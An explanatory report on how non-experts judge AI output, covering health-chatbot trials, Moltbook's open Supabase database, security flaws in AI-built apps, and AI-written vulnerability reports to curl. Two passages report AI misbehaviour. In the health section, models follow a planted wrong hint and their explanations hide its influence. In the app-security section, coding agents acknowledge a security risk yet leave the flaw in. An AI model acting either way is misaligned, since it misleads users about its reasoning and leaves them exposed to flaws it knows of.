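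Whether the gap closes depends on what an expert can still add. In an invented example, either a non-expert or an expert could review a document of 100 passages. The non-expert catches 30% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct passages, while the expert catches 90% and wrongly rejects 1%. We assume that each reviewer fixes every error they catch and spoils every correct passage they reject.

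| Wrong passages in the final document | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits | 20 | 5 |
| The non-expert edits | 22 | 13 |
| The expert edits | about 3 | about 1.5 |

With the weaker model, the non-expert repairs six passages and spoils eight, so the editing barely matters. With the stronger model, they repair one or two and spoil nine or ten, because there are fewer errors to find and more good passages to damage. Their finished document is still better than the one they produced with the weaker model, but it would be much better if they left the draft alone. The gap between them and the expert would then shrink from about 17 errors to between three and four.

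This advice works for documents where a few errors are acceptable, because any error the model makes stays in the final version if nobody edits it. Five weak sentences won't ruin a marketing article, but one wrong access rule can open a database to strangers. A better model is less likely to write such a rule, but a non-expert still needs someone else, or a suitable test, to find out whether it has.

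## Health questions: how lay people judge and use AI answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 non-experts read answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health service had written some, and a language model had written the others. Physicians had already sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, but the participants didn't know which were which.

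| Average rating out of 5 | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |

The participants trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers. They trusted the inaccurate ones about as much as the doctors', with differences small enough that they could be due to chance. Ratings of validity showed a similar pattern. Participants were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice, even when the AI advice was potentially harmful or would have sent them for medical care they didn't need.

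Physicians judged whether the answers were correct, participants judged whether they were plausible, and for the AI answers the two judgments were only weakly related. If the ratings follow bell curves, a trust rating for an accurate answer had roughly a 56% chance of being higher than one for an inaccurate answer, compared with 50% if readers couldn't tell them apart. The completeness ratings are even less informative, because omissions are hard for non-experts to notice.

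Doctors who answer strangers online tend to be brief, which may explain part of the preference for AI. People who say in a survey that they would follow advice also may not do so. The model is now old, but lay readers may find newer ones just as hard to judge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 real questions from a Reddit forum. Five physicians gave the three models different ratings, while ten lay readers liked them all. The study had very few raters, but lay readers have shown a similar preference for AI answers to legal questions.

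### The Oxford trial

People with a health problem also have to describe it and then decide what to do about it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the whole process with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

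The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the figures for people who used their usual sources.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
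| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The people without a chatbot did better than chatbot users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing an action. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually that of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, found that an internet search slightly improved the diagnoses of 5,000 US adults but made no difference to their choice of action.

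The fall from 95% to under 35% in identifying a relevant condition is the most striking result, but the choice of action matters more to a patient, and the models often got that wrong even without lay users involved. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time but picked the right action only 48.8% of the time. Someone who gave it every detail and followed its recommendation would still have made the wrong choice about half the time.

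When participants had to name conditions, a relevant one came up in about 69% of conversations overall (65.7% with GPT-4o, 67% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+). About 26 percentage points were therefore lost because the models lacked information or misinterpreted what users wrote. At least another 34 points were lost because participants' final answers left out a relevant condition that had come up in the conversation.

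The test's design may explain some of that second loss. Participants could name any number of conditions without a penalty, so copying every suggestion would have given them a score of about 69%. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants named 1.33. Some participants were presumably trying to pick the most likely condition. Others may not have bothered to write a longer list, since they were paid £2.25 for taking part.

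### Asking, recognising and acting

Getting useful help from a chatbot requires asking the right question, recognising a wrong answer and choosing the right action. A person can be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

People who ask about a symptom need to include the facts that decide the answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added any of it. One participant, playing a patient with gallstones, didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had started suddenly, which suggests bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. That was bad advice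 even without knowing about the sudden onset, because the symptoms both participants described can also mean meningitis.

Users can also steer a chatbot towards a wrong answer. Some participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Afolabi and colleagues tested a more explicit form of steering by giving models medical exam questions with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A patient who suggests stress might therefore get a well-argued case for stress, with no sign that their own suggestion prompted it.

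In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people interviewed worried that they might leave something out. Doctors deal with this problem by asking the patient questions, which is called taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis.

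Shekar and colleagues tested the ability to recognise a wrong answer in isolation. In the Oxford trial, 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants named. Participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another held back some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a clever way to check an answer without medical knowledge. A third corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone. One chatbot recommended calling the Australian emergency number, a mistake people in Britain could have spotted.

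Choosing the right action is difficult even with the right diagnosis. Someone may correctly suspect gallstones and still not know whether to wait for an appointment or go to hospital. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had lay people decide where to seek care before and after using either a language model or a good symptom-checker app. The language model left their accuracy almost unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after), while the app raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. Symptom-checker apps ask the questions themselves and finish with a recommendation, so the user has less to work out. But their accuracy varies widely, from 11.5% to 90% in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025).

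### What a doctor's review would repair

A doctor's review is most useful for recognising wrong answers, but doctors miss some too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with AI. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

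Citations made a large difference. The physicians judged whether the AI's sources supported its answer, and the results below cover the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right and rejected the AI's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |
| Physician was wrong and rejected the AI's correct answer | 66% | 23% |

The first row shows a catch rate and the second a false alarm rate, though each covers only some of the cases. Both fell steeply, and the gap between them shrank from 26 points to 12. The citation seems to have made physicians more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their decisions could still improve overall if answers with supporting citations are more often correct. But a source can support a general statement that doesn't apply to the patient, so a reviewer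 who checks the citation still has to check whether the statement applies.

Whether a reviewer can make up for a badly asked question depends on what the reviewer sees. A doctor who sees only the chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room cannot tell what the patient left out. With the whole conversation, the doctor might notice that nobody had asked how the headache began, but would still need to contact the patient and ask.

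A doctor can give a patient a better recommendation about what to do, but only if the patient asks for one. In the Oxford trial, four of the five actions participants could choose were ways of getting professional help, so participants were largely deciding whether to consult an expert and how soon. Someone who wrongly decides to stay at home misses the review that would have corrected the decision.

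### Have newer models closed the gap?

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. No published trial seems to have repeated their design with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the gap between the models and their users has narrowed. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes the closest thing to a replication, a Chinese trial that compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the trial's researchers don't appear to have published any results.

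Other studies show that models working alone still make mistakes about what a patient should do. Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* reports that 22 ChatGPT versions, tested on 45 real cases, have improved only slightly since GPT-4, with a best score of 74%. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency.

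How researchers pose the question also affects the score. One evaluation reported that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the evaluation's exam-style prompts were unlike real use. With more natural prompts, the average accuracy of five models rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

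The most encouraging results come from chatbots that ask users for more information. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google chatbot. One let users lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the AI, although they couldn't ask the users anything. People may also like being asked questions, since users in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) preferred a chatbot that asked for context to one that seldom did.

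Breda and colleagues measured the AI's diagnoses, not what users concluded from them. A study in another field suggests that users can improve a lot and still trail the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with newer models outperformed novices without AI on seven of eight benchmarks and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

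### From symptoms to security and regulation

Of the health findings, the difficulty of knowing what to tell a chatbot probably applies best to the workplace. The manager whose firm has lost a laptop may say that the disk was encrypted but not that the machine was on stand-by, because she doesn't know it matters. A chatbot that interviews her could ask about this. But she might have to find the laptop's owner before she could answer, whereas the Oxford participants had every relevant fact on the page.

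A wrong answer may be easier to recognise at work, if there is a law to look up or a test to run, than at home, where no one can check for bleeding around the brain. But a patient whose illness gets worse has another reason to see a doctor, while a database that is open to strangers can go on working normally for months.

Health and workplace questions differ most when people act on the AI's answer. The NHS website has public pages on when to seek help, and data protection regulators publish guidance on breaches, but no public page covers a particular company's firewall alerts. Patients also mostly risk their own health, whereas an employee's mistake can expose thousands of customers who never saw the chatbot's answer. The NHS couldn't cope if everyone with a headache consulted a doctor, but a firm can require staff to send every suspected breach to its privacy lawyer the same day, however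 minor it seems from the chatbot's answer. Employees then don't have to decide for themselves whether to consult an expert.

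## Moltbook: a working application with an open database

Moltbook opened in the last week of January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners. It looked much like the discussion site Reddit, except that in theory all the posts came from agents. Tech Edition's *Moltbook exposes user credentials after an AI-built platform flaw* quotes a 30 January post on X in which the founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. He said he had a vision for the architecture and AI made it real. Building software by instructing an AI, with little or no reading of the code it writes, is called vibe coding.

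*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the firm's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that let them read and change everything in its database. Wiz sells cloud security and ends its account with an offer of a product demo, so it has an interest in alarming readers. But another security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, found the same fault separately, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported his finding.

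The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people. The database also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of these conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the leak also exposed accounts outside Moltbook. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) mentions only 6,000 addresses, apparently counting only the agents' owners and not the 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product.

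Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed the first tables at 23:29 and several more at 00:13. The researchers then found that they could still edit anyone's posts, and retitled one to prove it. Moltbook blocked that at 00:44. Six minutes later the researchers found more open tables, and by 01:00 Moltbook had closed those too. The repair took less than three hours, but it needed four rounds even though specialists were checking each one. Despite the leak, Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook, as Sobhan reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026).

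### A public key and a missing rule

When someone opens a website, their browser usually downloads a program written in JavaScript, which anyone can read. Moltbook's program contained a key and the address of a database at Supabase, a company that hosts databases. On many sites, a server stands between the browser and the database and decides which requests to pass on. A browser can query a Supabase database directly, so the database has to make those decisions itself. On a properly configured site, a request for private messages works like this:

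1. The browser sends the request with the key. If the user has logged in, it also sends a token that identifies them.
2. The database compares each row of the messages table with the access rules for that table. In an example from Supabase, users may read a row only if their ID matches the user ID stored in it.
3. The browser receives the rows that pass. A stranger who hasn't logged in receives none.

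The name for this is row-level security, and developers can switch it on or off for each table. On Moltbook it was missing, so the database skipped the second step and returned every row to anyone who asked. With Supabase's default settings at the time, the same key could do very different things:

| Row-level security for a table | What a stranger with the key can do |
|---|---|
| On, with rules | Whatever the rules allow |
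| On, without any rules | Nothing |
| Off | Read, add, change and delete every row |

Making the key public was not the mistake, because Supabase's *Securing your data* describes it as "safe to expose with RLS enabled", where RLS stands for row-level security. That condition is easy to miss. One version of Expo's *Using Supabase*, a tutorial for app developers, calls the key safe to expose "since Supabase has Row Level Security enabled", as though this were true of every Supabase database. Another version is much clearer, warning that anyone with the key can query the database and telling developers to add rules to every table.

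Snap's *Hardening the Data API*, a copy of Supabase's documentation from late 2025, explains when the condition can fail. Row-level security was on by default for tables created in Supabase's dashboard, but developers had to switch it on themselves for tables created with SQL, which coding agents often use. A builder who asks a chatbot about the key in the web page may therefore hear that it is meant to be public, find the same statement in the documentation and still have an open database. The 72-hour deadline caused a similar problem because it was a real rule that applied to a different case.

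### Why the site looked finished

None of this was visible to someone using Moltbook. Agents could register, posts appeared and votes counted, just as they would have with the rules in place. Trying out a site can even push its builder towards the dangerous setting. A builder who keeps asking the AI to fix whatever looks broken will notice a rule that is too strict, because it leaves a page empty, but not a missing rule, because it causes no error.

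A non-expert could have run Wiz's test, which was to request a table without logging in and see whether anything came back. It takes one command, which a chatbot can write. But people will only think of running it if they know that a stranger can bypass the web page and query the database directly. Supabase also promised in its documentation to send daily emails about exposed tables without row-level security, though Wiz doesn't mention whether Moltbook received any.

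Knowing that AI-written code can be unsafe doesn't seem to be enough to make people check it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups were similarly aware of the risks. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers.

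### Flaws in 182 of 200 AI-built applications

To find out how common flaws like Moltbook's are, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 AI-built applications that were live on the internet. They searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. Such traces include a settings folder or a line crediting Claude as co-author. The researchers kept projects that AI had started and in which it had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the recorded changes. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all of them web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were live, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

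Two AI agents each audited every application twice, using different sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. Merging the duplicates left 2,125 possible flaws. Another AI agent then used harmless test attacks to investigate whether each one was exploitable, and narrowed the list to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers examined these separately and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

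Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical. The most common kind, which Moltbook also had, was a flaw in controlling who could see or do what, and it appeared in 64% of the applications. One login page let people in with only an email address, because the AI had left a note to add the password check later. More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security requirement that the user hadn't stated explicitly in the request.

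The study has no comparison group of human-written applications. The researchers cite figures from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, in which only 3.74% of applications had access-control flaws, but they warn against a direct comparison because the applications and the methods of finding flaws were so different. The study therefore shows that applications like these are usually insecure, but applications written by people might be just as insecure. The researchers selected applications by how much of the code AI had written, so some of the builders may have been experienced programmers. *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) applies the nine-in-ten figure to all 9,000 applications, although the researchers audited only 200.

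According to the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, GitGuardian found leaked passwords or keys in 3.2% of code changes made with AI, against a baseline of 1.5%. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks. The comparison suggests that AI use may increase leaks, but people who use AI may also be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects.

Deng and colleagues also tested what might prevent the flaws. They took 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, including these:

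| Condition | How often the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same request to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

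Asking for production-ready code, which takes no expertise, more than halved the rate of the flaw. Adding technical detail made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement, so a non-expert who tries to sound like an expert may get worse code. Asking for a review barely helped. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had acknowledged the risk but left the flaw in.

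### Programmers with and without AI

Testing whether AI makes code less secure requires comparing people who do the same tasks with and without it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind with 47 people, mostly students. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web. The results cover five short programming tasks.

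| Share of secure solutions | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Adding an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with AI rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among the AI users, those with insecure solutions tended to trust the assistant more than those with secure ones. One participant wrote tests for the assistant's code and submitted it when it passed, but the tests checked only whether the code worked. Another, who was weak in JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did".

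The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The group without AI was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points, and the difference across all the tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) describes an experiment from the same period that found little difference. He and his colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with AI introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

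Studies with newer models no longer find that AI makes code less secure, but they don't find much improvement either. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. On the harder task, which involved connecting a program to Gmail, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. No solution to either task was fully secure, even though the researchers had told the developers that security counted. The developers recognised only three of the 44 solutions written with Copilot as insecure, and eight of the 44 written without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

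*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 developers who used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among those whose programs worked, the average security score out of 5 was 2.07 with free Gemini, 2.26 with paid Gemini and 1.81 without AI, differences that could again be due to chance. At least 80% of the programs in each Gemini group stored passwords securely, compared with 60% of those written without AI. But more than 90% of the programs in every group had a flaw that lets another website send requests in a logged-in user's name. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it.

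All the participants could program, so the experiments compare their work with what they could have written unaided. Someone who can't program would have built no application without an assistant. Even if the assistant writes code as securely as an average developer, the result is an additional application that probably has a serious flaw.

### Safe defaults and automatic scans

Wiz argues that platforms should take over much of this work. AI assistants could switch on row-level security by default, and hosting services could scan for unsafe settings, so that users wouldn't need to know what row-level security is. A few weeks before the Moltbook leak, Supabase (2026) acknowledged that the feature can be complex for newcomers, and it has since changed an important default. According to Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026), a new table used to be reachable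 from the web as soon as a developer created it. From 30 May 2026, tables in new projects stayed closed by default until the developer opened them. Supabase planned to extend this to existing projects on 30 October, but tables that were already open would stay open.

This is an improvement, especially for tables that no visitor needs, such as a list of administrators. But a social network has to show its posts, so someone has to open that table. When an application requests a closed table, Supabase's error message includes the command that opens it. A coding agent told to fix the error may run that command, but the open table still needs row-level rules.

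Supabase also has an automatic check, described in its *RLS Disabled in Public*, which flags any exposed table that has row-level security switched off. It would very probably have flagged Moltbook's tables, but it doesn't test whether the rules are right. Suppose Moltbook had switched on row-level security with a rule that let any logged-in user read the private messages. The check would have flagged nothing, and anyone who registered could have read everyone's conversations. The same rule would have been fine for posts. Wrong or incomplete rules are a known problem. Deng and colleagues cite an official record from 2025 of Lovable-built sites whose row-level rules were insufficient.

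In their own sample, 261 of the 339 access-control flaws were in the code that runs on the server and one was in the configuration. A scan that checks only settings would miss most of these, although some may have been faulty row-level rules, which developers write as code. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports that the security company Xint found very few of the classic flaws that let attackers insert commands through a form. Flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of the flaws in small new applications and 28% in one larger application. If AI keeps getting better at avoiding the classic flaws, more of the remaining ones will involve who should have access to what.

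Other tools read the code or attack the running application. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes one from Lovable, a scan that uses language models to find and fix flaws. These tools have gaps too. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had an AI build six applications twice, with and without a list of security requirements. The requirements cut the number of confirmed flaws from 51 to 24, but only manual testing found the most severe flaw. Mousavi and colleagues tried a well-regarded scanner on one of their tasks, and it missed the relevant mistakes. They knew of no suitable scanner for the Gmail task.

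The best evidence for automation is how Deng and colleagues found their flaws. The initial list had 2,125 possible flaws, about ten per application, of which only 56% were confirmed. A non-expert with that list would have had no good way to tell which to ignore. Sorting real flaws from false reports takes an expert, as the maintainers of the open-source program curl have found. But after the AI agent had tested whether the flaws were exploitable, 92% of those left were real, and a non-expert could reasonably ask an AI to fix everything on such a list. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application.

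An audit still has to establish who should be able to see what, and the builder can help with this without security training. Anyone can write down that posts are public, that only the two agents in a conversation may read it, and that nobody may edit another agent's post. A coding agent can then write tests to try to break each rule, first as a logged-out visitor and then as another logged-in user. The tests would miss whatever the builder forgot to write down, and the builder could easily forget a list of email addresses for a product that hasn't launched yet.

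## curl: security reports written with AI and judged by maintainers

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and many other programs include its library, libcurl, to do the same job. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. He estimates that phones, cars, televisions, game consoles and servers contain up to 30 billion copies, as Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Moltbook could close its one database in under three hours, whereas a repair to curl has to reach all of those devices before everyone is safe.

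Anyone can report a suspected security flaw in curl, and almost everyone who does so now uses AI. The reports go to a security team, which in 2025 had seven members, all experienced maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project and decide what goes into its code). The team aims to publish rejected reports as well as accepted ones, so outsiders can see how experts have judged several years of AI output.

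### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how the team handled a report at the time:

1. The reporter described the suspected flaw in private on HackerOne, a website for such reports. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour.
2. Several members read the code and tested the claim, if possible with a reproducer, which is a script that triggers the problem. This took anything from hours to several days.
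3. If they agreed that the flaw was a vulnerability, they rated its severity as low, medium, high or critical and wrote a fix.
4. They published a warning with the new version of curl and gave the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Much of the difficulty is in the third step. A bug is any fault in a program, while a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm someone, for example by reading their data or running code on their computer. The curl project fixes every bug it knows about, but its policy lists many kinds that it doesn't normally treat as vulnerabilities. One is a fault that lets a malicious server crash curl but do nothing worse, because such a server could cause similar trouble anyway by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data.

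In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, Stenberg described a borderline case from 2022. If a server closed a certain kind of connection in the middle of a message, curl didn't notice and kept checking the dead connection as fast as it could, by default forever. The reporter considered this a vulnerability because a malicious server could trigger it easily. Stenberg replied that any server can make a transfer last forever by not sending the rest. Applications that care about this set a time limit, which would also stop the loop. He decided it was a "terribly annoying bug" and not a vulnerability, and the reporter disagreed.

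The team fixed the loop anyway, but the label still matters because a vulnerability gets a public warning, and administrators around the world may then hurry to install the new version. If too many warnings concern harmless faults, people may stop taking them seriously. Labelling a real vulnerability as an ordinary bug is worse for the people it affects, because anyone who puts off updating stays exposed without knowing it.

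### From one in six to one in twenty, and back

From April 2019, curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, up to $10,000 for a critical one. Of the 477 reports it received in the first five and a half years, 73 (about 15%) described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

By the middle of 2025, about a fifth of the reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, text that someone has generated and sent in without checking. One report from May 2025 described a new attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It looked credible, but the supposedly faulty function didn't exist in curl, and the included output from a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs) was fake. In a February 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, Stenberg said he had wasted "far too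 much time" on it, Brockmeier reported.

People kept finding real vulnerabilities in 2025 at about the same rate as before, roughly one a month. The reward programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by January 2026, 14 more than about 15 months earlier. The percentage of reports that were valid therefore fell mainly because many more worthless ones came in. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

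Curl's rewards for security reports ended on 31 January 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15–16% by April, and about twice as many reports were coming in as in 2025. Invented findings had almost disappeared. This helped curl's users but gave the maintainers much more work. The version of curl released on 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, nearly as many as the team used to confirm in two years.

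### Forty-five findings from Anthropic's scanner

In late October 2026 a maintainer enrolled curl in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. On 5 November the project received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium and 44 of low severity. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts on the 45 vulnerabilities, and the table compares these with the verdicts on earlier reports.

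| Maintainers' verdict | Reports, 2019 to 2024 | Reports earlier in 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% | 11% (5 findings) |
| Ordinary bug | 19% | about 43% | 80% (36 findings) |
| Neither | 65% | about 41% | 9% (4 findings) |

The figures for earlier in 2026 are approximate because they combine April's vulnerability rate with an average for bugs over a longer period.

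Three of the last four findings were not bugs. The fourth was completely wrong because it treated curl's safe behaviour as the flaw, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described. Someone who applied all the suggested patches without understanding them would have fixed some bugs but added a vulnerability to a program that runs on billions of devices.

Still, 41 of the 45 findings were real faults, compared with roughly six in ten of the reports earlier in the year. Only five were vulnerabilities, so the scan was very good as a list of things to fix but poor as a list of vulnerabilities.

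That second judgement depends partly on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The team had decided to gradually raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so unlikely problems that might once have qualified now count as ordinary bugs. There were so few findings that if the old standard had turned two of the 36 bugs into vulnerabilities, the share would have been 15.6%, the same as in April. Anthropic had also rated nearly all of the findings as low severity, so most of the disagreement was over the lowest severity level, where curl had raised its requirements.

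But an earlier scan had a similar result. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl and sent the project a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team accepted one (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The stricter standard therefore probably explains only some of the gap in November.

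Curl still has reason to read Anthropic's reports carefully. Stenberg has said the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial, but in September an Anthropic employee using the same scanner had reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. If someone uploaded a file of about the right size to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and then run its own code on the person's computer. Stenberg thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult, but the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

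### Judging whether a true finding matters

In 2025 much of the experts' work was recognising false findings. A non-expert could sometimes have done this too. For example, a search of curl's code would have shown that the function named in the HTTP/3 report wasn't there.

Most findings are now true, and if a report includes a good reproducer, almost anyone can check the finding by running the script and watching curl crash. But a crash doesn't show whether an attacker could gain anything from it. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, though he added that human reporters are bad at it too.

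The maintainers decide whether a fault matters by considering how people use curl, its documented behaviour and what an attacker could do without the fault. AI tools often find strange combinations of settings that make curl misbehave. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg objected to calling such faults vulnerabilities when nobody is likely to use the combination. In other cases, the misbehaviour happens every time, so a programmer would notice it long before an attacker could exploit it.

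Even the maintainers can't see how every company uses curl, though. A combination that seems absurd to them might be in some factory's control software, and only the factory could check. So when the maintainers call something an ordinary bug, they are partly making a well-informed guess about other people's programs.

The experts also change their minds. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026 mentions a report that he first confirmed as a vulnerability and then reclassified as "just a bug". Both researchers and maintainers have a stake in these decisions. Researchers want credit for a serious discovery, and Stenberg says they almost never understate a problem. Maintainers are proud of their code, and rejecting a reported vulnerability saves them from writing a warning. If an overloaded team raises its standard, it could be making a sensible correction or just trying to reduce its workload,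 and the percentages can't show which.

Outsiders have some protection against this. People can read the reports and object to a verdict, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. The CVE system also has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another organisation can issue one.

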